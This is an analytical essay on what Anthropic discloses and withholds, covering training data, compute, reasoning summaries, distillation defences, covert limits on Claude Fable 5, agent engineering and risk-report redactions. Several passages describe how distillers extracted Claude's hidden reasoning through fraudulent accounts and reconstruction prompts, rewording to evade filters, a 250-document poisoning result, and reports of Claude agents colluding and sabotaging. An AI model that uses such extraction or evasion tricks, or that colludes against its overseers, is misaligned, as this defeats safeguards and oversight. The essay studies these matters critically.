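The concern about accelerating AI development applies to some of this information. A precise description of the training data, including the share of each source and the filtering rules, could help another developer train a stronger model, much as a better algorithm would. But disclosing the names of licensors or the fact that a company scans books would accelerate development very little.

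Preventing misuse is a weaker reason for secrecy here, with two exceptions. In its risk reports, Anthropic redacts some details of how it filters out dangerous material, and these details could help someone get around the filter. The 2025 poisoning study found that 250 planted documents can give a model a hidden behaviour, which suggests that a list of the most heavily crawled websites would be useful to an attacker. This might justify withholding the list for a while, but it doesn't justify withholding the total amount of data or the collection dates.

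The book case adds a fourth reason, legal exposure. If a developer names its sources, their owners can learn whom to sue. This overlaps with the commercial reason because lawsuits cost money, but the secrecy affects different people, namely authors, musicians and website owners who may have a claim against the company. Protecting their rights is one of the main purposes of the European rule.

Anthropic still faced considerable legal exposure after the settlement. On 28 August 2026 Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued the company, Mann and Dario Amodei over song lyrics and sheet music, which they allege Anthropic obtained through pirate-book torrents, web scraping and scanned books, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026). The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley want nearly $50 million, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered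 Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. In October Anthropic told prospective investors that courts had not yet settled how copyright law applies to AI training, and that it believed in good faith that its use was fair, according to ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026).

Secrecy can also keep copyright owners from suing until the time limit has passed. Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat* reports that some authors opted out of the settlement and sued separately, and that Anthropic argues a three-year limit bars their amended claims. Anthropic made its downloads in 2021 and 2022, and the public learned the details much later. Many American courts start counting only when an owner could reasonably have discovered the copying, so secrecy delays lawsuits but is not a dependable defence against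 them.

None of this proves that lawyers decided what Anthropic left out. Its rivals' filings are just as vague, and a company that thinks it has done nothing wrong may still want to avoid lawsuits. The pirated libraries are the strongest evidence of a legal motive, because the other reasons for secrecy barely apply to them. LibGen was a well-known website, so naming it would have taught competitors almost nothing and would not have helped anyone build a weapon. The judge had already described the downloads in a public ruling when Anthropic posted its California filing, so mentioning them there could have done little except give future plaintiffs an admission from the company.

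## Training methods, compute and protection against copying

To build its own Claude, a company would need to know Anthropic's training methods as well as its training data. Anthropic guards these methods closely. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training methods, as the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* noted. It also limits what its employees know, and since 2025 it has limited what customers can learn from the product.

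### Compute multipliers

Dario Amodei described how Anthropic limits internal access to its training secrets in a 2023 podcast interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Anthropic had found changes to its models' architecture that made training more efficient, which it calls "compute multipliers" because each has the same effect as more computing power. It tells people about a given multiplier only if they need it for their work. Amodei said that if everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, the company would certainly have a leaker and a spy. Under Anthropic's rule, quite a few employees could leak one of the secrets, but very few could leak them all. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells protect themselves.

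Suppose a rival has $100 million for a training run, which buys 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If it learns of a threefold multiplier, it can train a model about as good as one that would otherwise need 1.2 × 10^26 operations and cost $300 million. Or it can spend about $33 million on the model it had planned and the other $67 million on experiments.

Multipliers can also compound. If Anthropic had four independent threefold multipliers, an employee who knew all four could give a rival an 81-fold gain (3^4), compared with a threefold gain from an employee who knew only one. Dividing the secrets among many people therefore limits how much any one of them can leak, even though more people then have something to leak.

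Real gains would probably be smaller, since a rival may already have found something similar. They also depend on the rival's computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If Anthropic's multipliers behave like this, a leak would help a large competitor a lot but a university laboratory only a little. Secrecy would then hurt academic researchers less than it seems to, but the acceleration reason for it would also be harder to separate from the commercial one, because both concern the same few companies.

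Amodei acknowledged both reasons. He said that leaks from competitors were "narrowly helpful to Anthropic" but bad for everyone in the long run, and he encouraged other companies to adopt the same rules. A company that cared only about its own position would have less reason to give this advice. But Anthropic lost almost nothing by giving it, since its rivals already wanted to keep their secrets.

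Amodei also said that some of the secrets were just one-line equations, so a single conversation could give one away. Anthropic wanted stealing its work to cost more than training a similar model from scratch, but he said it had not yet achieved this. He expected a state to succeed if it made stealing Claude's weights a top priority.

Patel also asked Amodei whether Anthropic was counting on interpretability to make its models more capable. Amodei said no, but added that if it did help, the company might choose not to talk about it. This bears on the dispute over interpretability papers, because a lack of reported capability gains in Anthropic's papers doesn't show that there were none.

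Anthropic still cites acceleration as its reason for keeping research methods secret, most recently to explain its redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Kaplan's disclosure of December 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess how much computing power went into Claude. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high, and that in many cases the true figure was considerably lower.

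Because the wording is "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the first training stage of the Claude Opus 4 models. He now thinks that several of them stayed below 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high.

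Kaplan also published the pretraining loss of Anthropic models going back to the first Claude. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. He presented it alongside an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of the finished model. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post.

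| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The immediate reason for the timing of Anthropic's disclosure was that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's own loss curve on 22 November. He proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they are better at understanding and monitoring them. Kaplan wrote that laboratories rarely share such data and that he was "responding in kind".

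But Anthropic had already begun to disclose more in September, when it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper covers how the company allocates its computing power and how much of its research is done by AI. Anthropic tied the release to the debate about slowing AI development, because it wanted the public to have more information for that debate.

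Kaplan also argued that a limit based on loss alone would miss everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The first two rows of the table support this, since the two Sonnet models had the same loss but the later one was clearly more capable. The compute figure supported Anthropic's case for a lower legal threshold. Laws in California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for treating a model as a frontier model and imposing safety duties. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25, and Kaplan now argued that a developer might stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26.

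The numbers Anthropic chose to reveal helped its side of a policy argument. They also showed investors, a few months after the company filed to go public, that it could build leading models fairly cheaply, though nothing suggests that this influenced the decision to reveal them. But by revealing them, Anthropic also told lawmakers that most of its own new models fell below their threshold, which invites stricter rules for Anthropic too.

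The disclosure makes the earlier silence harder to justify. Nobody can train a model from a count of operations, so the figure gives competitors very little technical help. It could still be what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, since rivals could learn from it that better methods exist. But that risk had not changed between June and December. Anthropic must have thought either that the danger was small all along or that the public debate had become important enough to outweigh it.

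Meanwhile, people were basing policy on the wrong numbers. Anthropic had spent six months asking for a lower threshold before it published what was probably the best evidence for one. backslashN gave another example, Plan A, a proposed international agreement whose designers thought developers could safely publish their algorithms as long as inspectors monitored every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs much less computing power than they assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to exploit those algorithms too.

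This last point also strengthens Anthropic's case for keeping its methods secret. Nesov supposed that Fable 5 had needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer multipliers gave a threefold gain. Someone with those multipliers could then train an equally strong model with 10^26 operations, right at the legal threshold. Who knows the methods matters more when a dangerous model requires less computing power. However, Kaplan added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments and generating data.

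A rival could not learn from Kaplan's disclosures how to reproduce the results. They give no exact compute figure for any model and don't explain any multiplier. Even the loss figures are hard to use, because they depend on the text a company tests with. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki listed the difficulty of comparing laboratories as a weakness of his own proposal.

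### From full reasoning to summaries

Competitors can also learn from Claude itself. A modern language model usually writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers a hard question. When Anthropic introduced this feature with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it let users read the reasoning in full. Anthropic said this would help people check and trust the answers, but warned that it might also help attackers design jailbreaks.

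Anthropic changed this policy three months later, when it released the Claude 4 models in May 2025 and began using a smaller model to summarize long reasoning. It said that most reasoning was still short enough to show in full, and that customers who needed the original text could contact its sales team. In its developer documentation, Anthropic said the summaries were meant to prevent misuse, but it did not specify what kind.

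Anthropic has since been much more specific about copying. In October 2026 it published a test of how much Claude's full reasoning helps someone imitate the model, which the Chinese financial journalist 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A model that Anthropic trained on complete reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

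This is good evidence that hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective, but 71.8% is still a respectable score, so hiding it doesn't prevent copying. It also disadvantages ordinary users, who can no longer see every step that led to an answer, and outside researchers who study whether a model's stated reasoning is honest.

### Distillation and the defences against it

Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The developer sends a strong model thousands or millions of prompts, collects the replies, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the strong model grade answers from the model it is training, and use the grades for reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when other companies distil Claude without permission.

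Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Some of what it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, later Claude's hidden reasoning |
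| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, directing several tools at once |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours it had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model. DeepSeek got around the missing reasoning by asking Claude to imagine and write out, step by step, how it might have reached an answer it had already given.

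Anthropic announced stronger defences on 12 October. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it estimated from early evidence that they had cut the data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. 许 describes three layers:

- **Access to reasoning.** With Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, customers who open a new developer account after 31 August 2026 can't edit the record of Claude's earlier turns, a trick distillers had used to draw out its reasoning. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones.
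- **Filters.** A two-stage classifier, a program that sorts requests, looks for attempts to extract the reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate it into another language. It wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- **Costs.** Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for requests that its most accurate filters block.

The company has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack.

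The claimed reduction is hard to assess from outside. It refers to the amount of reasoning text extracted, which Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes as now "10 to 100 times lower". Distillers can still train on Claude's ordinary answers and summaries, so the abilities they copy may have fallen by much less. Anthropic also can't count extraction that it fails to detect, so some of the measured drop could come from distillers disguising themselves better.

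Anthropic was unusually open about how the defences work, even though details of a defence can help attackers. It wanted to persuade other companies to build their own, because distillers will otherwise move to a less protected model. It also said that turning distillers away had cost it "meaningful" revenue, on trillions of tokens. This is a real sacrifice in the short run, but we can't infer much about the motive from it, because a company that thought only of profit might also turn away a customer who was using the product to build a cheaper competitor.

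### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and restricted what Claude would teach people about building AI. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was the first Mythos-class model available to the general public. Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for the model disclosed on page 13 that Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. The examples included AI chip design and systems for training a model across many computers.

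Fable 5 already had filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When one of these flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Under the new limits, Fable 5 would still reply, but Anthropic would make the reply worse without notifying the user. It would do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or using a version with a small amount of extra training. According to a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic expected the new limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

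Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models had become good enough to speed up the development of their successors, and it worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also pointed out that its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

The backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best tools for his work in an underhand way, Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the covert limits "secret sabotage". Critics cited in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* said that academics might unknowingly study a weakened version of the model. A programmer who received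 bad advice on training a network couldn't know whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered. The small share of traffic affected doesn't remove this doubt, because anyone working on AI could reasonably suspect that they were in it.

Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic backed down and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reports Anthropic's reasons for hiding the filter in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible filter by rewording a request until it gets through, so it would have needed more time to make one robust. It could target a hidden filter more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly and interfere with fewer innocent requests.

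The explanation is plausible, but people can probe the biology and cybersecurity filters too, and Anthropic had made those visible from the start. It had apparently done the extra work for those subjects but not for this one. To its credit, it had disclosed the hidden limits in the system card, and users would have struggled to find them otherwise.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June and stopped hiding the restriction on frontier development, but the restriction remained. Opus 4.8 now answered flagged requests, and users saw a notice each time. Developers who connected their own software to Claude received a reason for the refusal. Anthropic warned that the visible filter might block more harmless requests at first. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction altogether.

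### Competitors or careless developers?

Critics thought the Fable 5 limits protected Anthropic's market position. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted the visible filters for biology and cybersecurity as consistent with Anthropic's stated concerns. He asked why the company misled users only about AI research, and concluded that this measure had more to do with staying ahead. Ball thought the episode greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior". Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before the release, which did not help its case.

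Fast AI head Jeremy Howard objected, more fundamentally, that Anthropic kept using its best model for its own frontier research while limiting everyone else's use of it, so the frontier continued to advance and Anthropic's advantage over other developers grew. This would indeed have been a poor way to slow AI development as a whole, if that had been the aim.

Anthropic's stated concern was narrower than that. It didn't want to speed up developers with weaker safeguards, which is also its first argument against distillation. A company that copies Claude's abilities doesn't automatically copy the training and filters that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. If it then publishes the weights, anyone can remove whatever protection is left. Anthropic says this has already happened, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu copied the cyber abilities of leading American models.

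Outsiders can check part of this argument, which they can't do for most of Anthropic's reasons for secrecy. They can test how readily a released model helps with an attack and compare it with Claude, but they can't easily check how much of the model's ability came from Claude, because the evidence is in Anthropic's records of who used which account.

The argument fits the distillation defences better than the Fable 5 limits. Those limits depended on what a user asked, not on how careful the user was, so they applied equally to a reckless start-up, a university and a rival with safeguards as good as Anthropic's. The terms of service are broader still, since they forbid building a competing model however safe it is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, said in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's motives could well include both competition and safety. He still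 considered the restriction legitimate and thought only the concealment was a serious mistake.

Anthropic could answer some of the criticism by exempting researchers whose identity it has verified, but this would be difficult. The company reported in February that distillers had most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups to set up fraudulent accounts.

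## Agent engineering and displays of capability that Anthropic does publish

Anthropic says very little about how it trains Claude, but it publishes a lot about how to get more work out of a finished model. On 1 December 2026, its research index listed 30 posts on engineering and 20 on science, compared with 50 on alignment. Some of these posts help other developers build more capable systems, and others show how capable Claude has become.

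Agent engineering advice and displays of capability are a useful test of Anthropic's publication policy. Commercial interest and concern about acceleration both favour withholding a training method, but commercial interest favours publishing advice for software developers and impressive results. If Anthropic withheld such work, or at least explained why it didn't, that would suggest that concern about acceleration has some influence on its decisions independent of commercial interest.

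### A standard for connecting models to tools

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a search engine or a file editor, and decides for itself what to do next. Until late 2024, developers usually had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each tool or data source. With 10 applications and 20 tools or data sources, that could mean 200 connections.

On 25 November 2024 Anthropic released an open standard to replace them, which it described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The owner of a data source writes one "server" for it, and the developer of an application writes one "client". The same 10 applications and 20 sources then need 30 pieces of software. Anthropic also shared ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems.

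Competitors can reuse all of this. OODA Loop's *Anthropic proposes a new way to connect data to AI chatbots* noted at the time that the protocol works with any company's models, and PrivacyTools' *Model Context Protocol* lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its later adopters. Anthropic said the protocol should lead to "better, more relevant responses" and to working code in fewer attempts, but gave no measurements.

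Giving the protocol away also made commercial sense. Few companies would have written servers that worked only with Claude, which had a much smaller audience than ChatGPT. Once OpenAI's customers wanted the servers too, Claude could connect to far more tools than Anthropic could have supported alone, though rival models gained the same connections.

### Advice on building agents

A month later Anthropic published *Building effective agents*, which shares what the company learned from working with dozens of teams building agents. The article describes five ways to combine calls to a model. In one, a central model breaks a task into parts and hands them to other models. In another, one model writes a draft, a second criticises it, and they repeat this until the draft is good enough. The article also gives detailed tips about tools. For example, Anthropic's own coding agent kept making mistakes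 with relative file paths until the company changed the tool to require full paths.

Anthropic claimed no measured gain for any of this and advised developers to start with the simplest design that works. Little of the advice depends on Claude. The developers of the programming framework Spring AI have reimplemented the patterns in a way that makes it easy to switch to another company's model, as Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents* explains.

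*How we built our multi-agent research system*, which Anthropic published in 2025, includes performance figures. When a user asks Claude to research something, a lead agent plans the search and starts several subagents, which look into different aspects at the same time. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions.

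Outsiders can't check the 90.2% figure because the test is private. Much of the gain probably comes from using more tokens. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

Still, the post could save a competitor much trial and error. Anthropic described the mistakes its early agents made, such as starting 50 subagents for a simple question, and which instructions helped. It also open-sourced sample prompts. In a blog post on *How we built our multi-agent research system*, Willison (2025) wrote that the account had overcome his scepticism about such systems.

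In November 2026 Anthropic described how it had a much larger team of agents repeat work from September, when it published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote out a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The figures for the second run come from *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026).

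| | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | One-third as many |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | One-seventh as long |
| Model | Internal model, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | A specialised platform and occasional directions from a researcher | General-purpose tools and a lead agent |
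| Material from earlier runs | About 7% of the non-boilerplate lines, from failed first attempts | 47 proved lemmas |

These are large gains, but nobody can tell how much the new setup contributed, because the second team also had a newer model, many more agents and some finished lemmas. A competitor could copy most of the setup from the post. A single shared machine had reached its limit at about 100 agents, so Anthropic gave each agent its own small virtual machine and had the agents coordinate through one database. Martin also describes the safety controls. The agents had no internet access, a classifier checked every command before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. These details might help developers who already plan to run a thousand agents do so more safely.

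At least one competitor already knew how to build teams of agents. On 31 August, Google (2026) had publicised its own framework for them, which it said had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science.

Anthropic benefits commercially from publishing this work. It launched Fable 5.2 on the day it published the post, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises the Fermat proof alongside the price, $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the roughly 2 billion output tokens of the November run would cost a customer about $80,000. Anthropic sells more tokens when its advice persuades customers to run many agents instead of one. It also has an e-book on the subject for engineering managers, *Building Effective AI Agents*, with examples from customers such as Coinbase.

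### Using a model and training one

Anthropic could defend these posts by distinguishing advice on using a model from research on training one. Learning how to organise subagents doesn't give a rival a stronger model, as learning a better training method could. The rival could also work out much of this advice by experimenting or by watching how a competitor's product behaves. Willison had already reverse engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and discovered that it hands some tasks to a subagent.

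Anthropic's own data partly support this defence. Anthropic found that switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than giving Sonnet 3.7 twice the token budget. If that is typical, the training methods it keeps secret matter more than the advice it publishes. Some of the advice is also too specific to help rivals much. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, for instance, deals with the behaviour of a single model.

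But the company's publication rule doesn't include this distinction. Anthropic's 2023 definition of capabilities research refers to "AI systems", which on a plain reading includes a lead agent with a group of subagents. The examples in the essay suggest that the company was thinking mainly of the models themselves, but it could clarify this in a sentence.

The distinction also matters less as agents do more AI research. A developer who can run 1,000 agents reliably can have them write training code and test new ideas, so advice on using models also speeds up training. The worry behind the June limits on Fable 5 was that models could speed up work on their successors. That worry seems to apply to the instructions for running 1,000 agents that Anthropic published five months later.

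### Mathematical results from unreleased models

Some engineering posts are displays of capability as much as advice. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It has 100,000 lines, cost $20,000, and can build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. In the second half of 2026, though, the most striking displays were in mathematics.

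In August Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy it, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) says the company didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

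On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude. On 2 December the company released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which asks whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, a well-behaved rule for moving points) on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that maps no such part into itself.

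| Result | What the public received | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August | Paper, short note for experts, Lean proof | Two specialists read the paper |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | Lean proof, written walk-through, excerpts of Claude's reasoning | Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise the theorem, reviewed the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Lean proof and a short personal note | Several groups re-ran the computer checks |
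| Invariant subspace problem, December | Paper and Lean proof under an open licence | Auditors rebuilt the proof and ran three separate checkers |

Outsiders can check these results better than almost anything else Anthropic publishes, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. The Riemann proof came as 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of code. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that by the next day every file had compiled and a second, independently written checker had found no errors. For the December result, *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

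Outsiders can't learn from what Anthropic published how to build a model that finds such proofs. Anthropic released neither the internal research models nor an account of how it trained them. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right starting point and that Claude then "far outpaced" him, but outsiders can't measure how much the people contributed because they can't repeat the collaboration with the same model.

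The proofs may still be somewhat useful to rival developers. A developer could train a model on the September proof, which alone is more than five times as long as Mathlib, the main public library of mathematics in Lean. This would be a mild form of distillation, which Anthropic tries to prevent elsewhere. A model would probably learn less from a finished proof than from the reasoning that led to it, and Anthropic published only excerpts of that reasoning.

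### The promise about demonstrations

The 2023 promise to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities covered cases like these, where Anthropic shows what a model can do without publishing how it built it. When Anthropic released Claude in 2023, it pointed to the narrower gap with public models, but in 2026 it displayed results from models it had not released. A limited search found no explanation from Anthropic of how it reconciles these displays with the promise. The closest it came was in the August post, where it called the zeta-function result "the latest example of the speed of progress" in AI mathematics. That is a reason to tell people about the result, but it doesn't address the harm the promise was meant to prevent.

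Alpöge finished the Riemann proof late on a Sunday night and messaged Dario Amodei to ask about announcing it. He says they "figured it out" and that there was "a constraint to respect", which he doesn't explain there. He published that Friday, and took sole responsibility for feeling that he couldn't wait any longer. He released only the Lean code because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought would be inappropriate to post. He also anticipated an "obvious cynical view" of the timing, perhaps one involving Anthropic's stock market listing, and called it false. His account shows that the leadership considered the release, but he doesn't say whether anyone raised the risk of acceleration.

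The public learned something important from the result. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, called the hypothesis the warning sign people had most often named in advance. He feared that the methods would generalise to anything testable, including making AI better at building AI. Someone who shares his fear has a reason to want the result public, since a warning sign is useful only if people can see it.

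Demonstrations can also help people who don't know which experts to believe. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel explains that he had heard some well-informed people predict superintelligence within a few years and others predict an imminent plateau. He wanted to see a model solve a problem he knew to be hard, so he challenged AI companies to do a particle-physics calculation, and Claude did it within about a month. Anthropic also publishes unflattering results, such as *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which describes collusion and sabotage among groups of Claude agents.

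Rivals learn from demonstrations too, and the best evidence comes from Alpöge. The timeline of his proof begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI had announced, as Mowshowitz notes, and ends on 16 November. Alpöge also writes that an earlier OpenAI result convinced him that the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous one, "was going to fall". So a researcher at one company got both ideas and confidence from another's published mathematics, and used them in less than six weeks. This sped up mathematics, not necessarily the development of stronger models, but companies that compete over famous problems have a reason to build such models.

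Many mathematicians object for other reasons. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics complained that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity" and that no human being understood the proof. It also doubted that anyone could be certain the proof was correct, but the computer checks soon resolved that doubt. The advisory group AGMAI went further in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models altogether, and to release any significant results they do find responsibly. Its survey of mathematicians received more than 600 replies. The respondents' main concern is human understanding, so they want companies to explain more of what they release.

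Formally proving known theorems is easier to defend than racing to solve open problems. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard said the Fermat result reveals nothing new about mathematics, but he expects the techniques to expose errors in published work and make referees' jobs easier. Anthropic could have provided most of that benefit without advertising the speed of its newest model.

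When Anthropic showed Mythos Preview's hacking skill in April, it could at least point to software that needed repair. The mathematical results didn't require anyone to prepare for a comparable emergency, so delaying them would have harmed the public less. Each display probably accelerated AI development only slightly, since OpenAI and Google were announcing similar results. But the same could be said of publishing many of the training methods that Anthropic keeps secret, since rivals may well discover them independently.

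## Redactions in Anthropic's risk reports, 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic marks the redactions in its risk reports, and it has let METR read the redacted text and comment on it publicly. Outsiders therefore know more about these omissions than about most other information Anthropic withholds. When the company leaves a training method out of a research paper, for example, readers usually can't tell that anything is missing.

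### How a redacted risk report works

Anthropic first writes a full version of the report for internal use. For the public version, it removes sensitive passages, marks each cut and may add replacement text. An outside reviewer reads both versions under a confidentiality agreement and writes an opinion on the report's argument, and sometimes on the cuts. Anthropic checks this opinion for confidential information before the reviewer publishes it.

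The public gets a second opinion on whether the redacted facts matter. The reviewer can also confirm that Anthropic marked its cuts and didn't change the text elsewhere, which readers can't check themselves. But the value of the opinion depends on how independent the reviewer is and how much access Anthropic allows.

SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report for each new frontier model. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

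Under this law, a company can redact a detail to protect a trade secret without claiming that the detail is dangerous. The permitted reasons don't include the risk of speeding up AI development, so a company with that concern has to present the detail as a trade secret or a threat to public safety. The developer must keep the full text, so state investigators could ask for it later, but unlike Anthropic's policy on software flaws, the law sets no date for publishing it. The redaction rules cover only what a developer publishes to comply with the law, which may not include everything in Anthropic's risk reports.

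Anthropic publishes those reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary and which it can change at any time, unlike California's rules. Three new versions took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the last of these, version 3.4, is still current. When Anthropic made risk reports a regular requirement in February 2026, it said that it would publish them with some redactions and that outside reviewers would see an unredacted or minimally redacted copy. It later revised these rules, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists "Redaction scope and transparency" among the changes to the policy since the previous report.

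### METR's review of the 2025 pilot report

Anthropic tried out the procedure in 2025, before its policy required any such report, with a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. On 20 August it gave a small team at METR a draft showing the planned cuts and replacement text. After both sides had made several revisions, METR published its opinion in late October in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

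Anthropic asked METR to judge the cuts by four tests.

| Test | Question | METR's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did Anthropic cut, and how much? | Relatively small technical passages, all marked where they occur |
| Justification | Are the publicly stated reasons sound? | Yes, and the missing text fits them |
| Balance | Do the cuts weigh Anthropic's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in transparency? | Yes |
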